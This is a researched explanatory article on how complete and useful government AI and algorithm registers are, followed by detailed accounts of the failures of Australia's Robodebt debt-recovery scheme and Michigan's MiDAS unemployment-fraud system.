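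American entries can err in the opposite direction. A chatbot that an entire department uses may count as a single use case, the same as a model that one laboratory uses to sort images. Eric Ueland, a senior official at OMB, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. But an agency can also make a separate entry for each task its staff give a chatbot, and GovExec found 102 use cases that run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot. In 2025 some agencies also began to publish a separate inventory of their commercial AI products, so a chatbot could move from one list to another without anyone using it differently.

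In Canada, several departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. It could count as one system or several, depending on how much each department changed it and who filled in the form. The Dutch tax authority merges related algorithms before publishing them, which makes the register easier to read but means its 35 entries aren't comparable with 35 from an agency that lists every component.

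Comparing agencies by the number of AI use cases they report can be misleading. NASA, which awards no benefits, reported 425 for 2025. The Social Security Administration, which pays Americans' pensions and disability benefits, reported about 33, of which 17 support service delivery and benefits processing.

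## How much do the registers miss?

A register's coverage is the share of systems in use that it lists. Measuring coverage requires a second source, because the register doesn't show which systems it omits. Auditors and researchers have checked registers against surveys of agencies, laws that permit automation, systems they already knew about, and other lists for the same country. Most of these tests found large gaps. None gives a dependable coverage rate for a whole government, and the most quoted figure, 5% in the Netherlands, is easy to misread.

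### The Dutch five percent

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government bodies, chosen for their effect on citizens and companies, to list the AI systems they used and any they had experimented with in the previous five years. All 70 replied. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the Algorithm Register (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024, English summary).

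The 5% is 22 of the 433 systems. The Court's full report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), divides the 433 into 167 running experiments, 141 systems or experiments that had ended, 120 systems in use and 5 of unknown status. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered 18% of the systems in use, which is the highest share the data allow.

Some of the unregistered systems also did not need to be registered. In a written parliamentary exchange, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Ergin and Szabó, 2025), Ergin, a member of parliament, asked why the figure was only 5%. Szabó, the state secretary responsible, replied that public bodies need not register an experiment that has no effect on citizens or companies, or a system whose effect is mainly indirect. About two thirds of the 433 systems mainly served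 internal processes. The 5% therefore shows that the register was a poor guide to AI in central government, but it is much weaker evidence of how many systems were missing that should have been registered.

The survey also left out most of the software that decides cases, because the Court counted only systems that learn from data. This excluded rule-based programs, such as those that calculate tax assessments, although the register is meant to include them and they affect far more people.

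Of the 287 AI systems in use or on trial, the bodies surveyed reported a documented risk assessment for 132 and none for 81 (28%), and they did not know about the other 74. Another widely repeated finding from the survey, that more than half of the government's AI had no risk assessment, is true only if those 74 are counted as having none, which brings the total to 54%. Some of these systems were at an early stage, and the bodies planned to assess them before use. But the Court did not check the assessments the bodies reported, and a third of the systems they classed as high-risk had none.

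The bodies probably had more than 433 systems. The Court did not check whether their lists were complete, and it excluded military and national security systems as well as AI that officials use on their own initiative. The lists probably also omit some AI bought from suppliers, because bodies may not know they have it. They had bought 83 of the 287 current systems, and one body told the Court that it could now acquire AI without realising it, because ordinary software increasingly includes it.

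The Court also saw an incentive to class systems as low-risk, since the EU's AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk ones. Three bodies had classed their systems for comparing fingerprints differently, as minimal, limited and high risk. They may have had good reason, because the class depends on what the system is used for. Szabó rejected the concern, partly because a regulator will be able to punish bodies that misclassify their systems. The ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems first, so a ministry that puts a system in a lower class has one fewer to register, and its coverage appears to improve.

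### What has changed since 2024

By mid-2025 some ministries could compare what they had published with what they had promised to publish. In July the justice ministry reported that it and the asylum ministry had published 3 of the 10 high-risk AI systems they had promised, or 30%, and 11 of the 22 impactful algorithms, or 50% (Ministerie van JenV, 2025). These are better measures than the 5% because they leave out systems that nobody had undertaken to register, but they still depend on the ministries' own inventories and classifications.

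In August 2025, the Dutch government acknowledged that entries were increasing quickly but that more work remained. A 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, cited in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. By June 2026 the share had fallen to about 43%.

The Dutch data protection authority's February report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), rates progress on registration and transparency as insufficient, as it was the previous summer, because registration is barely mandatory and the public can consult only a selection of algorithms. The rating covers companies as well as government, but the authority specifically called for a legal duty on public bodies to register their algorithms, to be introduced soon. It also found that organisations often mislabel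 AI systems as algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). A public body could register a mislabelled system and still leave it out of the count of high-risk AI.

The AI Act provides for a separate EU database of high-risk systems, which should eventually help. But as Peljto and colleagues point out, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The two Dutch ministries work in these fields.

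The 5% figure is therefore out of date, but no later figure replaces it because none comes from asking the same bodies the same questions.

### Starting from the law

The OAIC, the office of Australia's information commissioner, instead searched federal law for provisions that let a computer program make decisions, and found them in 64 statutes covering 23 agencies. In October 2025 its staff looked through each agency's website, using the kind of simple searches a member of the public might try. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions: the tax office, Services Australia (which pays benefits), and the departments of veterans' affairs and health. Nine referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it.

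Four of the 23 agencies disclosed that they automate decisions, but the disclosure rate is 17% only if all 23 do so. The reviewers did not ask the agencies whether they automate decisions, and they stress that permission to automate does not prove use. They looked for outside evidence, such as news articles and independent reviews. The text of their report counts two more agencies that probably automate decisions, while its agency-by-agency table marks three. If there are no others, four of six or seven users disclosed it, or 57% to 67%. The true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 67%, and writing to each agency to ask would have narrowed the range considerably.

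The review is more conclusive about what agencies disclose. None of the four made clear how it used automation in practice, and none of the 23 had published a policy on it. One regulator says on its website that it does not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight, but the reviewers found elsewhere that its online portal calculates fees automatically. Both can be true, since calculating a fee doesn't require AI. Most automated decisions in Australia's federal government come from fairly simple rules, so an accurate statement about AI can still leave out most automation. The commissioner wants agencies to publish a list of the decisions they automate, whatever the technology.

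Asking public bodies directly can turn up many more systems. A 2024 survey for the NSW Ombudsman counted at least 275 tools across state agencies and local councils in New South Wales. The true total could be higher, because the count includes only what the bodies reported. The survey gives some idea of how many entries a register for a single Australian state would need, but it doesn't show what share of systems a register covers, because it wasn't a check on an existing one.

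### Looking for a particular system

The 42 federal bodies in Canada's AI register make up about a fifth of the country's departments and agencies. That share isn't a coverage rate, because a missing agency may have no AI or may have failed to report what it has. The register would be more informative if agencies with nothing to list had to say so.

Das and colleagues also searched the register for Chinook, a system they already knew about. Canada's immigration department uses this software to process applications for temporary visas, study permits and work permits. It has been widely criticized, yet no system of that name is in the register. The department may have left it out on purpose, listed it under another name, or not regarded it as AI. In the last case, Chinook would fall outside the register's scope but would matter just as much to applicants.

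One missing system can't show what proportion of all systems is missing. But a search like this tests whether people can find the systems they have reason to look for, and it doesn't require an estimate of the total. Journalists and lawyers in any country could repeat it with few resources, using a list of systems that courts, audits or newspapers have already revealed.

The Tracking Automated Government register, an independent list compiled at Western University in Ontario, also indicates what the Canadian government leaves unpublished. It contains 303 automated tools, and government assessments were publicly available for only 4% of them, or about 12. Federal policy requires agencies to assess the impact of their automated decision systems and publish the results. That policy may not apply to every tool on the list, so 4% is not a compliance rate, but exemptions would have to be very common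 to explain a figure that low.

### Entries with little in them

A register can also list a system but leave out the information that someone would need to question its use. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records from national lists and international collections that together cover 72 countries. They grouped the fields into 23 kinds of information and distinguished structural omissions, where the form has no field for the information, from reporting omissions, where the agency leaves the field blank.

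A missing field and a blank one need different remedies. If the form has no field for appeals, officials can't provide that information until someone redesigns the form. Officials who leave an existing field blank need a reminder, a deadline or a penalty.

The lists most often lack the fields that matter to someone contesting a decision. Every list gave a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and most included a description. Only the US inventory had a field for appeals. Only the Dutch and US lists had one for risks, only the French and Dutch lists had one for the legal basis, and only the French and US lists had one for external evaluation.

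US agencies filled in an average of 54.9% of the available fields, the lowest share of any country studied, while Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore all reached 100%. However, a high percentage is easier to reach on a short form. The US inventory covers 21 of the 23 kinds of information and Argentina's covers five, so an average US entry still contains about 11 or 12 kinds, more than twice as many as a complete Argentine one. The number of fields completed is a fairer comparison than the percentage, although it doesn't show whether the answers are useful. Only the US form has an appeals field, and agencies often leave it blank.

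Agencies can also fill in fields incorrectly. In December 2023 the GAO reported that 15 of the 20 federal AI inventories it reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Two of them included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI, so a list can include too much as well as too little. The inventories have changed since then, so this result is not an error rate for the current ones.

### Two lists of the same country

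Das and Guha also checked whether lists made by different organisations contain the same systems. They compared several national registers with international collections, the largest being Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of government technology projects. The two lists for Norway overlapped substantially, but the two for Britain had almost nothing in common, and neither did the two for the Netherlands.

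Two incomplete lists can sometimes be used to estimate how much both of them miss. Biologists use the method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, then the first batch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. The same reasoning gives a formula for registers:

N = (list A × list B) / matches

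Norway's national list has 179 entries and the European collection has 65 for Norway, with 48 on both. The national list therefore contains 74% of the Norwegian systems in the European collection. If it also contains 74% of all Norwegian systems, the total is 179 × 65 / 48, or about 242. The two lists together contain 196 different systems, which would leave about 46 on neither.

The implied totals in this table are this reference's own calculation, based on Das and Guha's counts.

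| Country | National list | European list | Matches | Share of European list also on national list | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 74% | 242 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21% | 565 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4% | 2,990 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5% | 28,100 |

The Norwegian estimate is at least plausible, but the British and Dutch ones are not credible as totals, for reasons that also help explain why coverage is so hard to measure.

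The formula divides by the number of matches, so every match that researchers miss makes the estimated total too high. Das and Guha's procedure proposed 490 possible pairs across all the countries they compared, and they accepted 81 after checking them by hand. They left out ambiguous pairs and warn that different names, languages and levels of detail may have hidden others. In Germany, which has no federal register, the same application does sometimes appear on several public platforms under different names, according to a 2025 study by Lorenz that Peljto and colleagues cite. If the British lists had 30 systems in common instead of 6, the estimate would fall from 2,990 to about 600. Even with perfect matching, 6 is such a small number that chance alone could put the total anywhere between about 1,400 and 8,200.

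The formula also assumes that any system could have appeared on either list, but the lists differ in scope. The Dutch register includes simple rule-based software, while Das and Guha kept only those projects from the European collection in which AI was the main technology. A rule-based tool for processing changes of address therefore adds to the Dutch total but can't produce a match. Das and Guha also matched entries one to one, so when many Dutch towns each register the same product, all but one of those entries have no counterpart. The British register covers mainly central government, while the European collection can include local bodies.

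The table's 5% for the Netherlands matches the audit office's 5% only by coincidence. The audit office compared the register with what 70 central bodies reported in 2024. Das and Guha compared a much larger register, dominated by municipalities, with a European list in 2026.

Finally, the lists have to be independent, meaning that a system's presence on one doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. But an agency that publicises a project is likely to get it onto both lists, which produces extra matches and makes the estimated total too low. Copying between the lists has the same effect, while compilers who look for whatever the other list lacks would push the estimate up. The Norwegian figure also has this weakness. Pilots make up 69% of the European entries that were also on Norway's list but only 35% of those that were not, so some kinds of project were clearly more likely than others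 to be on both, and Norway may well have more than 242 systems.

A sound two-list estimate would start with a narrow population, such as all the software that a country's central agencies used on a given date to make or recommend decisions about individuals. Both lists would have to use that definition and count systems in the same way, with one entry for a product that many offices share. They would also need separate origins. A register and purchasing records might do, although purchasing records would miss software that agencies wrote themselves. Permanent identifiers would make matching easier, and researchers could check a sample of unmatched entries with the agencies to estimate how many matches they had missed. A third list would help them detect dependence between the first two and partly correct for it.

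The Dutch audit office nearly had the data for this. It had its survey list and the 22 matches with the register, but lacked the number of AI systems that the register held for the same 70 bodies, including any the bodies had forgotten to mention in the survey. An auditor could add that comparison to the next survey with little extra work.

### Do registers make anyone accountable?

Das and colleagues argue that a partial register can make a government look accountable without making it so. In their analysis, Canada's register presents AI systems as reliable tools and not as part of decisions that people might want to contest. Someone refused a visa learns little from it about how the decision was made or how to challenge it. The researchers fear that registers could reassure the public at first but damage trust later, when people discover how little an entry lets them do.

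Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen made a similar criticism of the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki, which covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They called the result "ethics theater", according to Peljto and colleagues, who add that the body registering a system is usually the one using it and that nobody has to verify the entry. Nieuwenhuizen's research partly supports these criticisms. Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups told her that the published information was of limited use, and only 5% of the entries she examined included an assessment of fundamental rights.

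Registers are valuable partly because most countries have nothing comparable. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which uses evidence up to September 2025, reports that fewer than one in five of 135 countries require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), considers knowing which algorithms are in use a basic condition for democratic control. An elected council can hardly question developers' influence over areas such as social services if it doesn't know which systems its officials use.

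Even an incomplete register gives outsiders something to check against. Because a public list existed, Ergin could ask the government why 95% of the reported AI systems were missing from it, and the Canadian researchers could ask the same about Chinook. Without a register, they would have had to establish what the government should have disclosed before they could criticise it for omissions.

Registers may also help the organisations that keep them, even if nobody outside reads them. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in an entry made officials consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks, which she called a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Peljto and colleagues report similar results from six case studies of Dutch public organisations, and conclude from the wider literature that registers work better for internal management than for outside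 scrutiny. That seems right so far, but the evidence for the internal benefit comes mostly from the Netherlands, and officials may overstate how much thought they give to their own entries.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Das and colleagues want scrutiny to start with registers but not stop there. Nieuwenhuizen suggests writing registers for specialists who can act on the information, such as regulators and campaign groups, because few citizens will do so. The Dutch government still describes its register as mainly for citizens, but says that public bodies, regulators and researchers increasingly use it too.

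Specialist readers would want to know why information is missing. A 2025 survey of 34 registers in the EU by Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana recommended that public bodies explain each gap in an entry. An agency that had not carried out a rights assessment would then have to say so in writing, and an auditor or a journalist could ask about it.

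## How did automated debt recovery go wrong in Australia?

Public inquiries into failed systems give far more detail than any register entry, and the inquiry into Robodebt is among the most thorough. Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme raised hundreds of thousands of debts, many of them false, using a method that benefit law did not allow. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, traced it from the first internal memos to the court cases that ended it.

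### From a tax record to a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's data mostly covered whole years. The inquiry's overview, much of which appears in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the department got from one to the other:

1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had declared while on benefits.
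2. If the two differed, the department sent the person a letter telling them to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year.
4. Wherever the averaged income exceeded what a person could earn before their benefit was due to fall, the system treated the difference as an overpayment and raised a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty.
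5. The department took the money out of current benefits or demanded a repayment plan. If a former recipient did not respond, it sent in private debt collectors, and it could also seize tax refunds.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and lives on benefits until the end of June. She correctly declares no income while on benefits. Her employer reports the A$26,000 but gives the whole financial year as the period she worked. The software divides the total by the 26 fortnights in a year and assigns her A$1,000 for each.

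To turn that into a debt, assume a benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These rates are invented to keep the sums simple.)

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her actual income | A$0 | A$600 |
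| Benefit due on her averaged income | not relevant, as she made no claim | A$150 |

The software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. She owes nothing, but the department adds the penalty and demands A$6,435.

If the employer had given the period as July to December, the same software would have found no debt. She could also have made things worse by going online and correctly confirming that she earned A$26,000 that year, because the software would still have averaged it. The letters contained no warning about this.

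Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Under the same invented rates, someone on benefits all year who hid A$2,600 earned in a single fortnight would average A$100 a fortnight and appear to have no debt. Averaging is reliable only when income is steady, and people on benefits often have irregular work. The department had evidence of this before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from those that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure does not show how large the differences were, but it was reason enough not to treat an average as proof.

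### What automation changed

Data-matching and averaging were both in use before the automated scheme. For years the department had compared its records with the tax office's and selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers rarely averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular.

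Robodebt removed most of that work. The department treated the tax data as correct unless the recipient proved otherwise. This moved the burden of proof from the department, which had legal powers to demand pay records, to recipients, who might have none. Reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to ask a former boss for help or reveal that they had been on benefits.

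The department's officers had once reviewed 20,000 cases a year. A limited release of the online system in mid-2016 involved around 1,000 people, and after the full launch in September the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken more than 40 years to review at the old pace.

The design also made it likely that people would not respond. In 2015 the department tested a manual version on 2,600 people, and about 60% did not reply. Some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. By 27 January 2017 the online system had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of the people whose cases had gone through it.

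Some of the faults were ordinary software errors. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it counted the same wages twice. Better testing could have caught these errors, but it would not have helped the woman in the example, because in her case the software worked as designed.

In early 2017, critics and the department argued publicly about the scheme's accuracy. About 80% of the initial letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. Letters that ended without a debt did take up people's time and cause worry, but the worst errors were among the 80%, in debts that averaging had created and nobody had managed to disprove. The critics' figure was a poor measure of accuracy because it would have fallen if fewer people had found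 the payslips to show they owed nothing.

Removing people from the process also failed to save money. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion but got about A$406 million, partly because the old reviews had targeted the largest discrepancies and had probably already recovered most of the money. Running the scheme and winding it up cost A$971 million, leaving a net loss of A$565 million.

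### What became of the warnings

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of the benefit law. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signed the briefing. Less than two weeks later, Human Services had a draft Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging or legal risk. The final version assured Cabinet that the way officials assessed income would not change.

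According to a summary by the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The Commission was harsher on some officials, who knew the plan still relied on averaging.

Later warnings came from inside and outside government. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers that the process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt properly. That December, Australia's main welfare umbrella group wrote to the minister to explain why averaging gave wrong results. Newspapers reported false debts and one young man's suicide. The Royal Commission later heard from the mothers of two men who had killed themselves after being pursued under the scheme, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

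People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can reconsider and replace government decisions. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment, and told the department to recalculate the debt from actual fortnightly pay. The department's lawyers saw no grounds to appeal. Human Services followed such rulings in the individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, other recipients could not know that they could win with the same argument.

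The Commonwealth Ombudsman had the best chance of stopping the scheme. Its investigation, which began in January 2017, covered the scheme's legality. That month Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who argued that averaging was acceptable as a "last resort" but cited no statute or case. Officials gave the Ombudsman this opinion and withheld the one from 2014. When the Ombudsman learned from another document that the department had once thought legislation necessary, it asked again. Officials then handed over both opinions and said that Human Services had since changed its plan so that people could correct the figures. That was untrue, because the original plan had also let people correct them.

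In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers and officials cited the report against their critics for two years. The Royal Commission found that officials had deliberately misled the Ombudsman. But by March the Ombudsman held two contradictory legal opinions, and still decided not to question the scheme's legal basis in the report. Although the Ombudsman depended on officials for the facts, it could have sought an independent opinion on the law.

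In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in draft advice that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version. The following March, the Ombudsman planned to discuss legality in a follow-up report but dropped that section after the head of Human Services wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". Less than three weeks later, government lawyers advised otherwise.

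### The courts and the inquiries

Two cases in the Federal Court brought the scheme to an end. The first applicant, Masterton, filed her challenge in February 2019. The department recalculated her debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, went to court in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. On 19 November, 32 months after Carney's tribunal ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone. It then settled Amato's case, and the court declared that her averaged income could not prove a debt. The scheme closed completely in June 2020.

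The Royal Commission referred six people to a new federal agency, the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The agency's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while the two departments were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency cleared the other four, including Morrison and the former head of Human Services, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence for a criminal case. Witnesses' key admissions to the agency can't be used against them in court.

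Compensation took almost as long. In May 2020 the government promised to refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, or cancel it if the person had not yet paid. That November it settled a class action for A$112 million. The claimants' lawyers later appealed, arguing that the sum was too low, and the parties settled again. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million goes to about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each. In September Parliament passed a bill exempting the payments from tax and from benefit income tests, which could otherwise have reduced some people's benefits, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* explains.

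### Why the published totals differ

Reports give anything from 381,000 to 526,000 as the number of people affected. Most of these figures are compatible, because they count different groups.

| People | Money | What the figure probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| 381,000 | A$746 million | People who had paid something towards an averaged debt and received a refund |
| 433,000 | A$1.73 billion | Everyone with a debt based on averaging, paid or unpaid |
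| 526,000 | not given | Everyone against whom the scheme raised a debt (794,000 debts in all) |
| 125,000 | A$475 million | Registered claimants who share the second settlement |

The first row comes from the Royal Commission. The second is from *Accountability and justice*, the report of a Senate inquiry, which gives a slightly higher sum of almost A$752 million for the first group. The third is from Carney (2026), *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, which draws on the Royal Commission's report. Carney calls all 794,000 debts legally unfounded. That may be too broad, since between 2017 and 2020 the department used averaging for only about 52% to 66% of the debts it calculated. It presumably used payslips or other records for the rest, and some of the people with those debts may have owed money.

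The sums also measure different things. The Royal Commission put the debts the government refunded or cancelled at A$1.751 billion. News reports now put the scheme's cost to the government at A$2.4 billion, which adds the two settlements to those debts. Most of that was never the government's money, so the A$565 million net loss is a better measure of the cost to taxpayers up to 2022, before the second settlement.

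### Was automation to blame?

The Royal Commission partly blamed the technology, calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm" and describing the software as extremely rigid, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A compliance officer who saw that a recipient had been out of work since January would have had reason to doubt a figure of A$1,000 a fortnight for the months that followed, but the software had no means of detecting the discrepancy.

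Others think the emphasis on technology is misplaced. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that people misjudged what the machine could do. Carney considers it a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making, because the government had done little more than remove its investigators from an old process. Robodebt clearly qualifies, however, under the broad definition that most audit bodies use. Carney also cites the social policy scholar Paul Henman, who argues that Robodebt "was not a techno-failure" and points to the culture of the public service.

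The scheme's history helps settle the question because the department ran it with different amounts of automation. Services Australia, as the agency is now called, lists four versions between 2015 and 2019. In the first, staff handled the cases manually, but they relied on the tax data in the same way, and the department's use of averaging rose sharply. In 2017, after the public outcry, the minister required a manual step before any debt was averaged, but more than half of the debts in the years that followed still involved averaging. Staff involvement did not make the debts lawful in either case, because staff applied the same rule as the software. Officers under the old system had protected people because they had the time, powers and instructions to find out what someone had really earned.

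Robodebt is better understood as an unlawful policy that automation enlarged. Income averaging made the debts false, and software allowed the government to raise hundreds of thousands of them. The forecast savings also depended on handling nearly every case without staff, so the government would have had little reason to adopt the policy if each case had needed an officer.

Automation wasn't the whole problem, since the 2017 version shows that putting an official back into the process isn't enough to fix it. Carney also doubts that a proper legal basis would make such a scheme safe, because only the courts stopped Robodebt, and they did so on a point of law. A lawful scheme with a serious mathematical error might have continued until a change of government. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit it. The government agreed to consider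 these reforms but has not completed them, and another Australian system later cancelled benefits unlawfully.

Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division. The lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that the scheme "was not technically an AI system", so an inventory limited to AI would not have listed it. A register that includes simple rules, as the Dutch one does, should have. Even then, an entry that described the system as matching tax data with benefit records would have been accurate both before and after 2015. It would have revealed the change only if it also specified who had to prove what a person earned and what the software did when nobody replied.

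## How did fraud detection go wrong in Michigan and the Netherlands?

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency switched on a system that could open a fraud case, decide it and start collecting the money without an official. Six months earlier, the Dutch benefits agency had started using a model that only scored applications for rent and childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In both places, as with Robodebt, people could lose money because they hadn't answered a letter. But Michigan automated far more of the process, so the two cases are a good test of whether counting automated decisions would detect this kind of failure.

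### How Michigan's system found people guilty

Patti Jo Cahoo drew unemployment benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer disputed her right to the money, telling the agency that she had quit voluntarily. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, posted a questionnaire to her online benefits account and emailed her to check it. By then Cahoo had stopped seeking benefits, and she later admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its letters unread. Because she had not answered, the agency, using MiDAS, found a year later that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

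Her case appears in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants. The ruling also explains how the system worked. When employers' wage reports did not fit what a person had claimed, MiDAS sent a questionnaire. People had 10 days to reply if they had agreed to paperless contact and 14 if they used the post. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the person stated that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS could not assess intent, even though the agency was accusing people of intentional deceit.

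MiDAS then sent two notices with the same title and form number, along with a list of the sums due. One notice explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The other said the person had misled the agency, without saying why the agency thought so. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days got a demand for the full sum plus interest. If they didn't pay, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

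Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires and fraud notices went to a house she had left. The agency collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016, and she said she learned of the findings only when she applied for benefits again in 2017. She conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. Unlike a caseworker, the software had no way to assess whether that was true.

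The agency also averaged income, much as Robodebt did. Khadija Cole's notice listed wages of exactly $733.45 for each of 13 weeks in the spring of 2014, which she argued could only have come from dividing a total evenly across the weeks. From those figures, MiDAS calculated that the agency had overpaid her by $362 a week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824.

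### Who took the officials out

CSG, a consulting company and the agency's main adviser, wanted the software to recommend decisions and an examiner to review them. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so the design still favoured the software's answer. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, and it recommended averaging income when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good figures. It advised the agency to tell people that the questionnaire concerned fraud and that ignoring it would count against them. The agency adopted the averaging but left the warnings off its new form and let the software decide alone.

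According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The judge could not tell from the record which director had received his advice. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, turned off the automated fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

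The next month the US Department of Labor warned her that federal rules required a full investigation before any finding of fraud, and that an automated system could not make the finding. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. In November, after the software had been deciding fraud cases for almost two years, the department formally concluded that the practice had broken federal regulations.

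### What the 93% covers

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a review that the agency finished in December 2016. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, published in January 2017 by Michigan Building Trades, gives the counts. The system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency re-examined 22,427 of them, fewer than half, and found no fraud in 20,965. The computer had decided the re-examined cases by itself.

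The agency later reviewed the rest, including cases in which staff had taken part. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) presents interim results for the staff-involved cases. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) contains the final figures.

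| Review | Cases examined | Who had decided them | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 22,427 | Computer alone | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | 14,454 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | 40,195 | Computer alone | 85% |
| August 2017, final | 22,589 | Computer, then an investigator | 44% |

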